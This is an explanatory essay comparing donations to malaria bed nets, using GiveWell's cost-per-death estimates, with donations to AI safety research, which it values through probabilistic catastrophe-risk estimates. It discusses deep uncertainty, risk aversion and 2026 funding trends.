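# Comparing AI Risk Reduction with Proven Health Interventions under Deep Uncertainty

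## What is being compared, and what makes the comparison hard?

A donor who wants to do as much good as possible with $5,000 could buy insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect children in poor countries from malaria. The donor could also fund AI safety, which is research, training and policy work meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Charity researchers use the term cause prioritisation for the question of how to split money between such different kinds of work. Philosophers, economists and the staff of large foundations have worked on this question, but they still disagree, partly about the facts and partly about how people should choose when little is known.

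The nets are easier to describe. GiveWell, an American nonprofit, looks for the charities that save or improve lives most cheaply. Its *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* gives a cost of about $3,000 to $8,000 for each death averted in the places where GiveWell supports net campaigns, so $5,000 averts roughly one death. The donor will never learn which child lived, but researchers know from trials that nets work.

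On the AI side, $5,000 pays for a small part of a salary or computing bill, perhaps at a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. If no catastrophe happens, nobody can check whether one would have happened without the work, because there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no control group. The donor has to estimate how likely the catastrophe is, how much the whole field can lower that chance, and how much $5,000 adds to the field.

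### Some terms

*Expected value* is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning $500 has an expected value of $5.

Health economists usually compare outcomes as different as blindness and death in *disability-adjusted life years*, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. If a child dies of malaria at two and would otherwise have lived in good health to seventy-two, the loss is 70 DALYs, and a bed net that prevents the death averts 70 DALYs. Putting AI safety on the same scale requires converting a possible catastrophe into DALYs, which is easy arithmetic given the probabilities.

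A gift's *counterfactual* effect is the difference between the world with the gift and the world without it. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation to distribute 92 million mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, or $3 a net. GiveWell thinks half of those nets would have reached people anyway, so each additional net costs $6. It expects the additional nets to avert roughly 67,000 deaths, or one for about every $4,100. In AI safety, likewise, if a bigger funder would have paid a researcher's salary, a small donor's $5,000 merely frees that funder's money for something else.

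The *marginal* effect is what the next dollar does, as opposed to the average dollar. Funders tend to take the cheapest opportunities first, so the next dollar usually does a little less than the last one. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, a post for the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Reid (2026) accepts that the added money lowers the marginal cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants.

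An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. An AI system that took control permanently might be one even if it killed nobody. People who work on such risks measure progress in *basis points*. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so cutting the probability of an existential catastrophe from 5% to 4.99% is a gain of one basis point.

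About eight billion people are alive, so reducing the risk of extinction by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many people with bed nets, at $5,000 a life, would cost $4 billion. By this crude count, which treats every life alike and leaves out everyone not yet born, AI safety work is more cost-effective than nets only if it can reduce extinction risk by a basis point for less than $4 billion.

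Nobody knows how much it costs to reduce AI risk by one basis point. This is a case of *deep uncertainty*, a situation in which there is no agreed or well-founded probability for the outcomes that matter. An insurer can look up the chance that a forty-year-old will die within the year in a mortality table, but there is no such table for the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. Two well-informed people might put that chance at 10% and 0.1%, and neither could point to a mistake the other had made.

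### Ten people, or a small chance of 1,200

Leave the AI aside for a moment. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by a research organisation that compares charitable causes, opens with a choice between two options. Option A saves 10 people with 99% certainty. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 99% chance of saving none. The expected values are:

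A: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives

B: 0.01 × 1,200 = 12 lives

Anyone who maximises expected value picks B. Many people hesitate, because if they pick B they will almost certainly save nobody, and ten people they could have saved will die. The hesitation grows as the chance of success shrinks and the number of lives at stake rises. Rethink Priorities asks whether someone content with B would also take a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion lives. That gamble also has an expected value of 12 lives, so by that measure it ties with B and beats A.

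Caution can favour either A or B. Suppose B could save only 900 people. Its expected value would fall to 9, below A's 9.9, but a donor might still choose it because they think the death of 900 people is the outcome most worth guarding against. A donor more worried about wasting the gift would lean towards A. In much the same way, nets appeal to donors who worry about waste, and AI safety to those who worry about the worst outcome.

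The puzzle states the 1% chance, but for AI someone has to estimate it. B is better than A only if the true chance is above 0.825% (9.9 divided by 1,200). If 1% is a researcher's best judgement and the plausible range is 0.1% to 2%, B's expected value could be anywhere from 1.2 to 24 lives.

A strict maximiser of expected value would reply that the spread changes nothing. If 0.1% and 1.9% seem equally likely to be the true chance, their average is 1%, and B is still worth 12 lives. This reasoning is correct if the average has some basis. Under deep uncertainty, though, a donor may have no good reason to settle on an average of 1% rather than 0.5%, and at 0.5% A would be the better choice.

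The comparison gets harder when the gamble can also do harm. Rethink Priorities adds an option C, with an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and a 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths, where the donor is unsure of both estimates. Taken at face value, these estimates make C the best option, with an expected gain of 36 − 18 = 18 lives. If the chance of harm is 2%, the expected gain is zero, and if it is 3%, C causes 18 more deaths than it prevents in expectation. A shift of one or two percentage points in a guess, too small for anyone to detect, determines whether C is the best option or worse than doing nothing. AI safety resembles C more than B if the work can backfire, for example if a technique for making AI systems safer also makes them more useful and so speeds up their development.

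### Where donors part ways

Two donors can read the same material and still choose differently, one buying bed nets and the other funding AI safety. They could be disagreeing about any of four things. It helps to know which, because an argument that would change a donor's mind about one may be irrelevant to another.

They might disagree about the size of the effect, which depends on how probable an AI catastrophe is and how much another million dollars of research would reduce that probability. These are questions of fact, but some of the relevant facts are not about AI. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* notes that work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, is worth much less if a nuclear war is coming soon. Better evidence would narrow this kind of disagreement, if anyone could get it.

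Both donors may accept that the best available figure for AI safety is, say, ten lives per $5,000, and still disagree about how far to trust it. Suppose the figure is the product of five guesses, each of which could be three times too high or too low. If all five are off by that much in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 243. The estimate for nets also depends on assumptions, but trials support the central one, that fewer children die when they sleep under nets. One donor compares the two figures directly, ten lives against one. The other first discounts the AI figure heavily, because it rests on guesses rather than measurements.

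The comparison also depends on the rule for choosing, which no experiment can settle. Two people could agree on every probability and every outcome and still disagree about what to do, as people do about A and B. Rethink Priorities distinguishes three attitudes that depart from expected value. Someone with risk aversion about the world gives extra weight to the worst states the world could end up in, which tends to favour work on existential risk. Someone with difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to the chance that their own gift does nothing or does harm, which tends to favour helping people who already exist. An ambiguity-averse donor prefers options whose probabilities are known, and so has a reason to avoid AI safety even when its expected value looks good.

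The last disagreement, over who counts, changes the break-even price the most. The $4 billion figure above included only people now alive. Suppose instead that humanity, if it avoids catastrophe, lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and each living eighty years. That makes 100 trillion future people. Reducing the risk by one basis point would then save 10 billion lives in expectation, which raises the break-even price to $50 trillion with no change in the assumptions about AI. A donor who counts future people equally and accepts the million-year assumption will find it hard to justify choosing nets on expected value. The $4 billion figure still applies for a donor who thinks merely possible people have no claim on anyone.

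Somebody who gives extra weight to family and neighbours has less reason to buy bed nets for children in the Congo, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm their family and neighbours too. Some moral theories also reject adding up small benefits across huge numbers of people. One is contractualism, which holds that we must be able to justify our actions to each person they affect. Rethink Priorities argues that contractualism favours the surest global health programmes over work on existential risk, even where the latter has the higher expected value. The intuition is that a child who is likely to catch malaria this year has a stronger complaint about not being helped than someone whose chance of dying in a catastrophe we could have slightly reduced.

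### The money in 2026

These disagreements now affect where substantial sums go. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to give time and money where they do the most good, has long supported both causes. Its critics tend to associate it with AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledges in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety gets the most emphasis, but says that global health has received much more money for many years.

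That may be about to change, at least among donors in this circle. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million to health and poverty programmes in its 2025 reporting year and expects to direct about $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The funding platform Manifund also tries to track other funders, and the rows in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are rough because many entries are best guesses and some money is counted twice, but double counting alone is unlikely to explain a threefold rise. None of these figures include government spending on malaria control, which is also large.

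Much more money may follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, went public in November 2026, and its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values that pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. It also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). If 1% of the founders' pledge went to nets, that would be more than twice what GiveWell directed in 2025.

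It is unclear whether the money will go there, to AI safety, or anywhere soon. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Anthropic describes the pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, and leaves their timing and recipients open. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The prospect of all this money changes what the donor's $5,000 would achieve if given now. Reid expects saving a life to cost more once other funders are supporting similar health programmes, which is a reason to buy nets early. Coefficient Giving also wants to spend early on AI safety, because organisations need time to hire and grow. But it reports that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, which makes it harder to say what another $5,000 buys.

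## How well do we know what a donation to global health achieves?

A bed net costs a few dollars and averting a death costs a few thousand, but nobody directly observes how nets lead to averted deaths. GiveWell estimates the deaths averted by multiplying a series of numbers, some from trials, some from household surveys, and some from its staff's judgement. Its $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is a good example because GiveWell researched it more deeply than its earlier net grants.

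### From nets to deaths averted

Each additional net costs about $6 instead of $3 because part of GiveWell's grant replaces nets that the Global Fund, an international body that pays for much of the world's malaria control, would have bought. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the Global Fund would have spent about $115 million on buying and delivering nets in the Congo without the grant. With the grant, GiveWell expects it to spend the same sum on delivery alone.

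The benefit of a donated net depends partly on how many people sleep under it. In its general report on nets, GiveWell assumes that people use 63% of delivered nets and that 1.8 people sleep under each. In its worked example for Uganda, 17% of those people are under five. GiveWell also thinks that about 25% of children in the Congo would have had a net anyway, for instance from a clinic.

Nets also wear out. In the DRC they stay in good condition for around 18 months, but campaigns are 30 to 40 months apart. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports that more than 80% of infants slept under a net in the months after a campaign, around 50% two years later, and about 20% after three years. About $54 million of the grant would therefore pay for second campaigns in five provinces where malaria is especially common.

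GiveWell estimates that without nets, malaria would kill 0.88% of Congolese children under five each year, one of the highest rates it has used anywhere. Few Congolese deaths have a reliable medical record, so GiveWell derives this rate from other estimates. It averages three sources for the share of children who die of any cause before age five, which range from 6.8% to 9.3%. It attributes 35.5% of those deaths directly to malaria, then adds 0.569 indirect deaths for each direct one, on the grounds that malaria weakens children who later die of something else. This raises malaria's share to 56%.

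The evidence is best for the effect of the nets themselves. *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria* (Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, 2018) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials. It covers 23 trials that assigned nets at random. Five of them, with 200,833 participants, compared treated nets with no nets and counted child deaths from every cause. Deaths were 17% lower with treated nets (95% confidence interval 11% to 23%). There were also 44% fewer episodes of severe malaria in two trials. The comparison with untreated nets is much less certain. The best estimate is a third fewer deaths, but the interval runs from a 64% reduction to a 23% increase.

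GiveWell relies mainly on the trials that counted malaria cases, where it takes the reduction to be 45%, and uses that figure as a guide to malaria deaths instead of putting the 17% directly into its model. This is sensible because malaria's share of child deaths varies, so a figure for all deaths would not carry over from one place to another. But it adds the assumption that nets prevent deaths about as well as they prevent cases.

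Conditions have also changed since the trials, which tested an older kind of net that owners had to re-treat with insecticide. Many mosquitoes have since become resistant to pyrethroids, the main chemicals in nets, and manufacturers have responded with nets that contain a second ingredient. GiveWell lowers its estimate of the effect by 5% to 30% to account for resistance, depending on the location and the mix of nets. For the Congo, it estimates that nets reduce a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56% per year of effective protection, again depending on location.

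The table below multiplies these numbers for $1 million. It uses GiveWell's inputs for the Congo where available. Net use, people per net and the share of young children come from GiveWell's general report, and 40% is the midpoint of the Congolese range. The last input comes from GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, a page on a December 2024 grant that GiveWell expected to avert 17,000 deaths among children under five and 10,000 among older people.

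| Step | Input | Result for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Additional nets | $6 each | 167,000 |
| Nets in use | 63% | 105,000 |
| People under them | 1.8 per net | 189,000 |
| Children under five | 17% | 32,100 |
| Children who would otherwise have no net | 75% | 24,100 |
| Child-years of protection | 1.5 years | 36,100 |
| Malaria deaths expected without nets | 0.88% a year | 318 |
| Child deaths averted | 40% | 127 |
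| Deaths averted at all ages | 10 older people per 17 children | 202 |
| Cost per death averted | | about $4,950 |

The rebuilt figure is a fifth higher than the $4,100 implied by GiveWell's totals, perhaps because young children use nets more than other people do and the table doesn't account for this. Replacing the 40% with the ends of the Congolese range changes the result to about $8,300 or $3,500 per death averted. If a young child's death counts as 70 DALYs, $4,100 per death averted is roughly $60 per DALY, or somewhat more because some of the people saved are older.

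### Moral weights and the funding bar

Cost per death averted is enough to compare two malaria programmes, but GiveWell also has to compare nets with programmes that mainly raise incomes. It does this with moral weights, giving a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year, 116 to averting the death of a child under five from malaria, and 73 to averting the death of someone older. These weights are value judgements, so a donor can reject them without disputing the facts about nets.

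GiveWell uses these weights to compare every programme with a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people living on $2.15 a day, which it puts at about 0.003 units of value per dollar. It rates the Congolese grant at 16 times the benchmark. Preventing deaths accounts for about half of that value, if the split between children and older people is the same as in the 2024 grant. Most of the rest comes from higher incomes later in life and from smaller benefits, such as fewer non-fatal illnesses. A donor who compares nets with AI safety only on lives saved therefore leaves out much of what GiveWell thinks nets achieve.

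The evidence for the income gains is thin. It consists mainly of two studies of historical malaria eradication campaigns, which found that children who grew up afterwards earned more. GiveWell cuts the combined estimate by 70% because of doubts about its quality, and is still concerned that these gains make up 25% to 40% of the modelled benefit.

Since May 2026 GiveWell has aimed to fund programmes that it rates at six times the benchmark or better, down from eight. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it lowered the bar because it expects more money, and the change may allow about $90 million in extra grants this year. GiveWell sets the bar where it expects to be able to fund everything above it. If it judges this correctly, an extra donation, such as the donor's $5,000, pays for something near the bar. Six times the benchmark corresponds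 to about $11,000 per death averted for a programme with the same mix of benefits as the Congolese nets. GiveWell also describes needs as far above its fundraising expectations, so the next donation may do better than that.

### Where the uncertainty is

For the December 2024 grant, GiveWell published a best guess for each input for Nigeria and a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true value. It recalculated the result at both ends of each range, holding the other inputs fixed. With every input at its best guess, the Nigerian nets are estimated to be 15 times as cost-effective as the benchmark, at about $4,300 per life saved.

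| Input (Nigeria) | Best guess | Range | Multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria death rate, under-fives | 0.68% a year | 0.34% to 1.02% | 7 to 22 |
| Years of protection per net | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 10 to 19 |
| Cost per child reached | $20.20 | $15.15 to $25.25 | 12 to 20 |
| Reduction in malaria deaths | 55% | 44% to 66% | 12 to 18 |
| Discount for other funders | 15% | 3% to 26% | 13 to 17 |
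| Children with nets anyway | 22% | 14% to 30% | 14 to 16 |

Uncertainty about the death rate changes the answer about two and a half times as much as uncertainty about the reduction in malaria deaths, which is the input the trials inform. No trial measures the death rate, and the ranges for these inputs are subjective judgements by GiveWell's staff.

The same worry applies to the Congolese death rate. GiveWell cites a study from Sierra Leone, where malaria transmission is similarly heavy, as support for its estimate. Researchers examined tissue from 294 children who had died and found malaria in the chain of causes for 43%. That is about a quarter lower than GiveWell's own figure for Sierra Leone, which is 56%, the same as its figure for the Congo. If 43% were right for the Congo, the cost per death averted there would rise from $4,100 to about $5,400.

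We are also somewhat unsure what other funders would have done. GiveWell says that roughly 16 of the Congo's 26 provinces would have gone without a campaign. Coefficient Giving (2026), which is paying for most of the grant, says that 10 would have entered the campaign cycle unfunded. The two organizations may be counting different things, but if the number of additional nets fell by the same proportion as the number of provinces, each death averted would cost about $6,600.

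GiveWell's sensitivity analysis for the whole grant gives 5.4 times the benchmark at the 25th percentile and 20.8 times at the 75th. This implies at least a one-in-four chance that GiveWell's largest ever grant falls below its funding bar. If deaths averted varied in line with the multiple, the cost per death averted would be about $12,200 at the 25th percentile and $3,200 at the 75th. This fourfold range covers only the middle half of the possibilities.

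Researchers can at least check the predictions against surveys. *Net Benefits* (Lim, Fullman and colleagues, 2011) compared household surveys from many countries and found that child deaths fell substantially as more families owned nets. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because families that get nets may differ from others in ways that also protect children.

GiveWell made a sharper comparison in the Congo, where campaigns reach the provinces at different times. It compared children born in the year after a campaign with children born just before it in the same province, and adjusted for the general decline in mortality. According to GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”*, mortality was 16% lower among the children born after the campaign, close to the reduction of at most 14% that its model implied. The confidence interval includes zero, so this result alone cannot rule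 out that campaigns had no effect. But all the groups born after campaigns, taken together, show a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.021). An independent researcher has redone the analysis, and GiveWell is still reviewing the results.

Comparing what a grant was expected to achieve with what happened is fairly new. In its general report on nets, GiveWell called its lack of attention to past predictions a weakness. It has since begun to publish these comparisons for some completed grants, as GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* describes.

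### Lives saved in 2025

*GiveWell's 2025 Metrics and Impact* reports that GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million, and estimates that the programmes it funded will save 86,000 lives. Dividing $427 million by 86,000 gives about $5,000 per life, but the two figures do not cover the same grants. The 86,000 covers only grants whose main aim was to reduce deaths, whereas the $427 million also paid for research and for work on family planning and livelihoods. If a tenth of the money went to these other grants, the cost per life for the rest would be about $4,500.

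The lives saved in GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* are also forecasts, and most of them lie in the future. The report counts a multi-year grant in full when GiveWell commits it, and some grants depend on conditions that recipients may never meet.

An average also hides large differences between places. In its list of grants for 2024, GiveWell expected vitamin A supplements to save a life for $953 in Niger and for $17,271 in Côte d'Ivoire. The treatment is much the same in both countries, but they differ in how many children were likely to die without it and how cheaply the programme could reach them.

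The 2025 aid cuts changed the conditions under which all these estimates hold. Early that year, stop-work orders, frozen payments and cancelled projects disrupted health programmes in many poor countries. GiveWell made 25 grants in direct response, worth $53 million, two thirds of it for malaria prevention and treatment. When money is short, countries tend to protect treatment for people already ill, and GiveWell warned that prevention, including net campaigns, was at high risk of losing funding.

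The cuts make other funders less likely to fill a gap, so a gift is less likely to displace their money. But campaigns need partners to deliver the nets, and those partners have lost funding too. The Nigerian estimate above predates the cuts and assumed that the US President's Malaria Initiative would keep supporting ten Nigerian states. GiveWell notes that the page does not take the cuts into account.

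GiveWell provided 36% of the money for the Congo's previous round of mosquito net campaigns and expects to provide about two thirds of the next. It worries that other funders will respond by committing less, which its model does not capture well.

### Degrees of proof

These health programmes are often called "proven", which is fair in comparison with AI safety, but the strength of the evidence varies a good deal within global health. GiveWell considers the case for vitamin A much less straightforward than it seems. The evidence at first looks at least as solid as that for nets, because GiveWell reads 11 large randomised trials as showing a fall in child deaths of about 20%, and the programme costs only $1 to $2 per child per year. But most of those trials are decades old, and fewer children now lack the vitamin in many places, so the benefit today may be smaller.

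Cost-effectiveness estimates can change substantially even for well-studied programmes. Until November 2025, GiveWell's benchmark for other programmes was the cash transfer programme of the charity GiveDirectly. New research then led GiveWell to conclude that this programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. GiveWell now uses a simpler benchmark, which counts only how cash affects recipients' own consumption.

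Deworming is much less well proven. The pills cost well under a dollar per child, and the main argument for them is that they might raise incomes decades later. In the late 1990s the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer phased free deworming into 75 primary schools in Kenya. Follow-up surveys up to twenty years later found that pupils from the schools that started earlier earned and spent more as adults. Few other studies have followed children for so long, and pooled trials find little effect on weight or school performance, which makes it hard to see how the pills could raise incomes so much. Epidemiologists who reanalysed the original data in 2015 found errors, and researchers still disagree about how much these matter.

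GiveWell dealt with this by shrinking the income result. Its models from the early 2020s counted about 13% of the measured gain, so a 10% rise in income would enter as 1.3%. Shrinking a striking result towards what one would have expected beforehand is a general but disputed technique. Here it implies that deworming probably does little for incomes, but that the pills are so cheap that a small chance of a large gain is worth paying for. GiveWell dropped deworming from its list of top charities in 2022, when it began to reserve the list for programmes with a high likelihood of substantial impact, but it remained willing to consider deworming for other grants.

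A donor who gave to deworming on that reasoning had already accepted a gamble somewhat like donating to AI safety, but had a randomised experiment to start from, which AI safety donors lack.

GiveWell has been directing a larger share of its funding to less certain programmes. Its top charities received 76% of the funds it directed in 2024 and 29% in 2025, a drop GiveWell attributes to what those charities needed that year, not to doubts about their quality. GiveWell used to suggest its Top Charities Fund to donors who wanted the most certainty. In late 2026, its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* recommended the All Grants Fund instead, which also pays for pilot programmes and research.

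### What the models leave out

GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness estimates extremely rough and warns against taking them literally. The estimates leave out some local effects. For example, GiveWell lists but does not quantify the risk that a larger mosquito net campaign could overload the Congo's national malaria programme and make its other work worse.

The largest omissions from GiveWell's model are the effects of child survival on the size of the population and on the growth of the whole economy. The model does include higher earnings for children who avoid malaria. Most children saved by bed nets will grow up, work and have children of their own. Parents who expect fewer of their children to die tend to have fewer births, which offsets some of the added population, though the size of this offset varies between countries. Economists disagree about whether falling child mortality raises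 income per person or spreads the same land and capital over more people.

Leaving these effects out would matter little if they were small, or if the good ones roughly cancelled the bad, but no one has shown either, and over centuries we don't even know whether they are good or bad overall. To be consistent, a donor who counts people not yet born when valuing AI safety should also count the descendants of children saved by nets, and the $4,100 figure includes none of them.

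## What do published estimates say a dollar of AI safety buys?

An estimate for AI safety, like GiveWell's figure of $4,100 per death averted in the Congo, is the product of several numbers. It uses fewer numbers than GiveWell's, but nearly all of them are someone's judgement.

### The four links

The first link in the chain is the probability of an AI catastrophe if the donor gives nothing. The second is the share of that probability that a given sum removes if the work succeeds. The third adjusts for the chance that the work achieves nothing or increases the risk. Multiplying these three gives the expected fall in risk. Multiplying that fall by the fourth link, the value of what a catastrophe would destroy, gives the benefit in lives or DALYs.

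Suppose the risk is 5% and a funder spends $1 billion. There is a 40% chance that the money removes 2% of the risk, a 10% chance that it adds 2% to the risk, and a 50% chance that it changes nothing. The expected fall is:

5% × (0.4 × 2% − 0.1 × 2%) = 0.03%, or 3 basis points

With 8.3 billion people alive, reducing the risk by one basis point saves 830,000 lives in expectation. A reduction of three basis points saves about 2.5 million, at $400 each. If the chance of backfiring were 30% instead of 10%, the reduction would shrink to one basis point and the cost per life would rise to $1,200. Above 40%, the money would do more harm than good.

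The 2% here is a share of the risk, so success lowers the risk from 5% to 4.9%. If it meant percentage points, success would lower the risk to 3% and the estimate would be 20 times larger. Writers often don't say which they mean.

### The break-even

The break-even price of $4 billion per basis point assumed that a catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, counted as eight billion people. With 8.3 billion people the price is $4.15 billion, so AI safety matches nets at $5,000 per life saved if it reduces the risk by about 0.24 basis points per $1 billion.

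For the donor with $5,000, this means lowering the probability of extinction by one in 8.3 billion, which saves one life in expectation. No one could detect a change that small, but no one could detect the effect of one extra bed net on a country's death rate either.

The break-even point depends on how much it costs to avert a death with nets. GiveWell's lowered funding bar implies about $11,000 per death averted for a programme like the Congolese one. If additional funding for nets averts deaths at that cost, AI safety spending has to reduce risk by only 0.11 basis points per $1 billion to match it.

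Other adjustments favour nets. If only one AI catastrophe in ten killed everyone and the rest killed few people, the break-even would rise tenfold, to 2.4 basis points. Counting DALYs instead of deaths multiplies the break-even by 1.75, because a young child's death counts as 70 DALYs, whereas the average person alive might lose 40. With both adjustments, the break-even is about 4 basis points per $1 billion.

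Timing also matters if only people alive today count. As a commenter on *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* pointed out, those people will gradually die and be replaced over the century, and the ones who remain will be older. A catastrophe in 2035 would take nearly as many years of life from people alive in 2026 as one tomorrow, while one in 2090 would take few. So a donor who gives no weight to future people should care more about AI safety the sooner they expect dangerous AI.

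### How likely is a catastrophe?

The first link has the most published numbers, and they disagree widely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, and the mean was above 10%. An earlier survey of 352 AI researchers also had a median of 5%.

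AI experts are not necessarily good forecasters, and people who have forecast well on other questions disagree with one another too. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, forecasters with strong records put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists put it at 3%. In the same year, Samotsvety, another group of forecasters with a strong reputation, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, about 66 times the tournament forecasters' figure for extinction. Extinction is a narrower event than catastrophe, which explains some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

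These answers all predate the advances in AI of 2025 and 2026, and the same people might answer differently now.

Even so, disagreement about the size of the risk matters less than one might expect. Suppose that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. If the risk is 0.38%, that is a reduction of 0.38 basis points, or about $3,200 per life, which is still cheaper than nets. At a risk of 5%, a life costs $240, and at 25%, about $50. So a donor can accept the sceptical forecasters' estimate and still prefer AI safety, as long as they accept the 1%. If $1 billion removes only 0.01% of the risk, nets cost less per life at a risk of 0.38% or 5%, and the two are roughly equal at 25%. The share of the risk that a given sum removes is therefore at least as important as the size of the risk, and there are no surveys of it on a comparable scale.

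### Estimates from when the field was small

The best-known estimates date from 2021 and 2022, when AI safety had far less money.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use AI as an example in arguing that effects on the far future should dominate large decisions. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1%, well below the 1% to 10% they find in expert opinion, and suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of that risk. The $1 billion would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or 0.1 basis points.

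If only present people count, that is about $12,000 a life, more than twice the cost of saving one with nets. Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion that AI safety is far more cost-effective therefore depends on counting future people. But they chose the 0.1% to be conservative, and replacing it with the 5% from the surveys cuts the cost by a factor of 50, to $240 a life.

Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested whether AI safety still looks best when future people don't count. Lifland started from an estimate by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. It was unclear whether this meant 1% of the risk or one percentage point, and Lifland used the smaller reading, 1% of the risk. Over 30 years, the spending would total $3 billion. If the total risk is 10%, as the philosopher Toby Ord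 estimated, this would reduce it by 10 basis points, or 3.3 basis points per $1 billion. Lifland put the cost at $375 per life.

This is one-twelfth of the $4,500 Lifland used for global health charities. Lifland still called the two approximately equal, because the AI estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Lifland's table also contains a range of $125 to $1,250 per life for work on existential risk in general, not AI specifically. It comes from a proposal for a fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each basis point of reduction in existential risk. A commenter on the post correctly objected that the price a funder might be willing to pay is no evidence that anyone can reduce risk at that price. Similarly, if GiveWell offered to fund anything that saves a life for $500, the offer would not show that such programmes exist.

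Another commenter, who had written about the question for 80,000 Hours, guessed that after the first $1 billion, extra donations to reduce existential risk might do 10 to 100 times less good. Applying that discount to Lifland's AI figure gives a cost of roughly $3,600 to $36,000 per life, so nets would save lives more cheaply over most of the range. Lifland replied that returns to AI work might not fall so steeply, because the field was too young to have obvious easy wins, but also doubted whether past work other than building up the field had done more good than harm.

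The most detailed of the older estimates comes from researchers who wanted to promote something else. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, compared AI safety with research on foods that people could produce if smoke or ash blocked the sun. Their calculation for AI safety works researcher by researcher:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe is about 5%, a weighted average of two methods of estimating it.
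2. About 500 researchers will be working on safety by the time dangerous systems arrive.
3. Doubling the total work would avert 3% of the catastrophes, so each extra researcher averts 0.006% of them on average.
4. The first researchers added do about 1.4 times as much as the average, because returns diminish.
5. Each new researcher eventually brings the total added to 2.3.
6. A career costs $6 million.

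Multiplying these means gives about 17 basis points per $1 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues instead gave most inputs a range and drew 32,000 random combinations, which produced a 90% interval from 0.2 to 100 basis points per $1 billion. They also estimate a cost of $16 to $12,000 per present life saved, which implies a slightly lower interval of roughly 0.1 to 70 basis points.

The input for step 3 ranges from 0.1% to 10%, so this one guess can change the answer a hundredfold. Two other choices make AI safety look better. The model counts the work of 2.3 researchers but the cost of only one, as the authors acknowledge. They also leave out the possibility that the work does harm, reasoning that this could affect food research just as much. That is defensible for comparing those two causes, but the omission matters more when they compare AI safety with GiveWell's charities.

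The estimate also needs updating because spending has grown. Five hundred careers at $6 million each come to $3 billion, and Manifund's rough totals for 2025 and 2026 alone add up to $2.4 billion. Denkenberger and colleagues assume logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total effort removes the same amount of risk. The value of an extra dollar is therefore inversely proportional to total spending. If the field spends $20 billion rather than $3 billion before dangerous systems arrive, the 17 basis points become about 2.6, or $460 a life, and the bottom of the interval becomes 0.03, or about $40,000 a life. Most of the updated interval still beats nets at $5,000 a life, but the case is weaker than in 2022.

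Denkenberger and colleagues concluded with 84% to 99% confidence, depending on the model and the amount already spent, that food research was more cost-effective than AI safety. They work on such foods, and their survey drew only eight responses, some from their own organisation. A donor who distrusts the food figures for these reasons should also be wary of the AI figures, which come from similar guesses.

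Other estimates give the effect of adding one person to the field in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of an existential catastrophe. A hundred microdooms make one basis point. The usual method assumes that a fully grown field would reduce the risk by some total, perhaps ten percentage points, and divides that total among its members. If a career averts ten microdooms and costs $6 million, that comes to 17 basis points per $1 billion. This result depends almost entirely on the assumed total, rather than on measurements of what researchers achieve.

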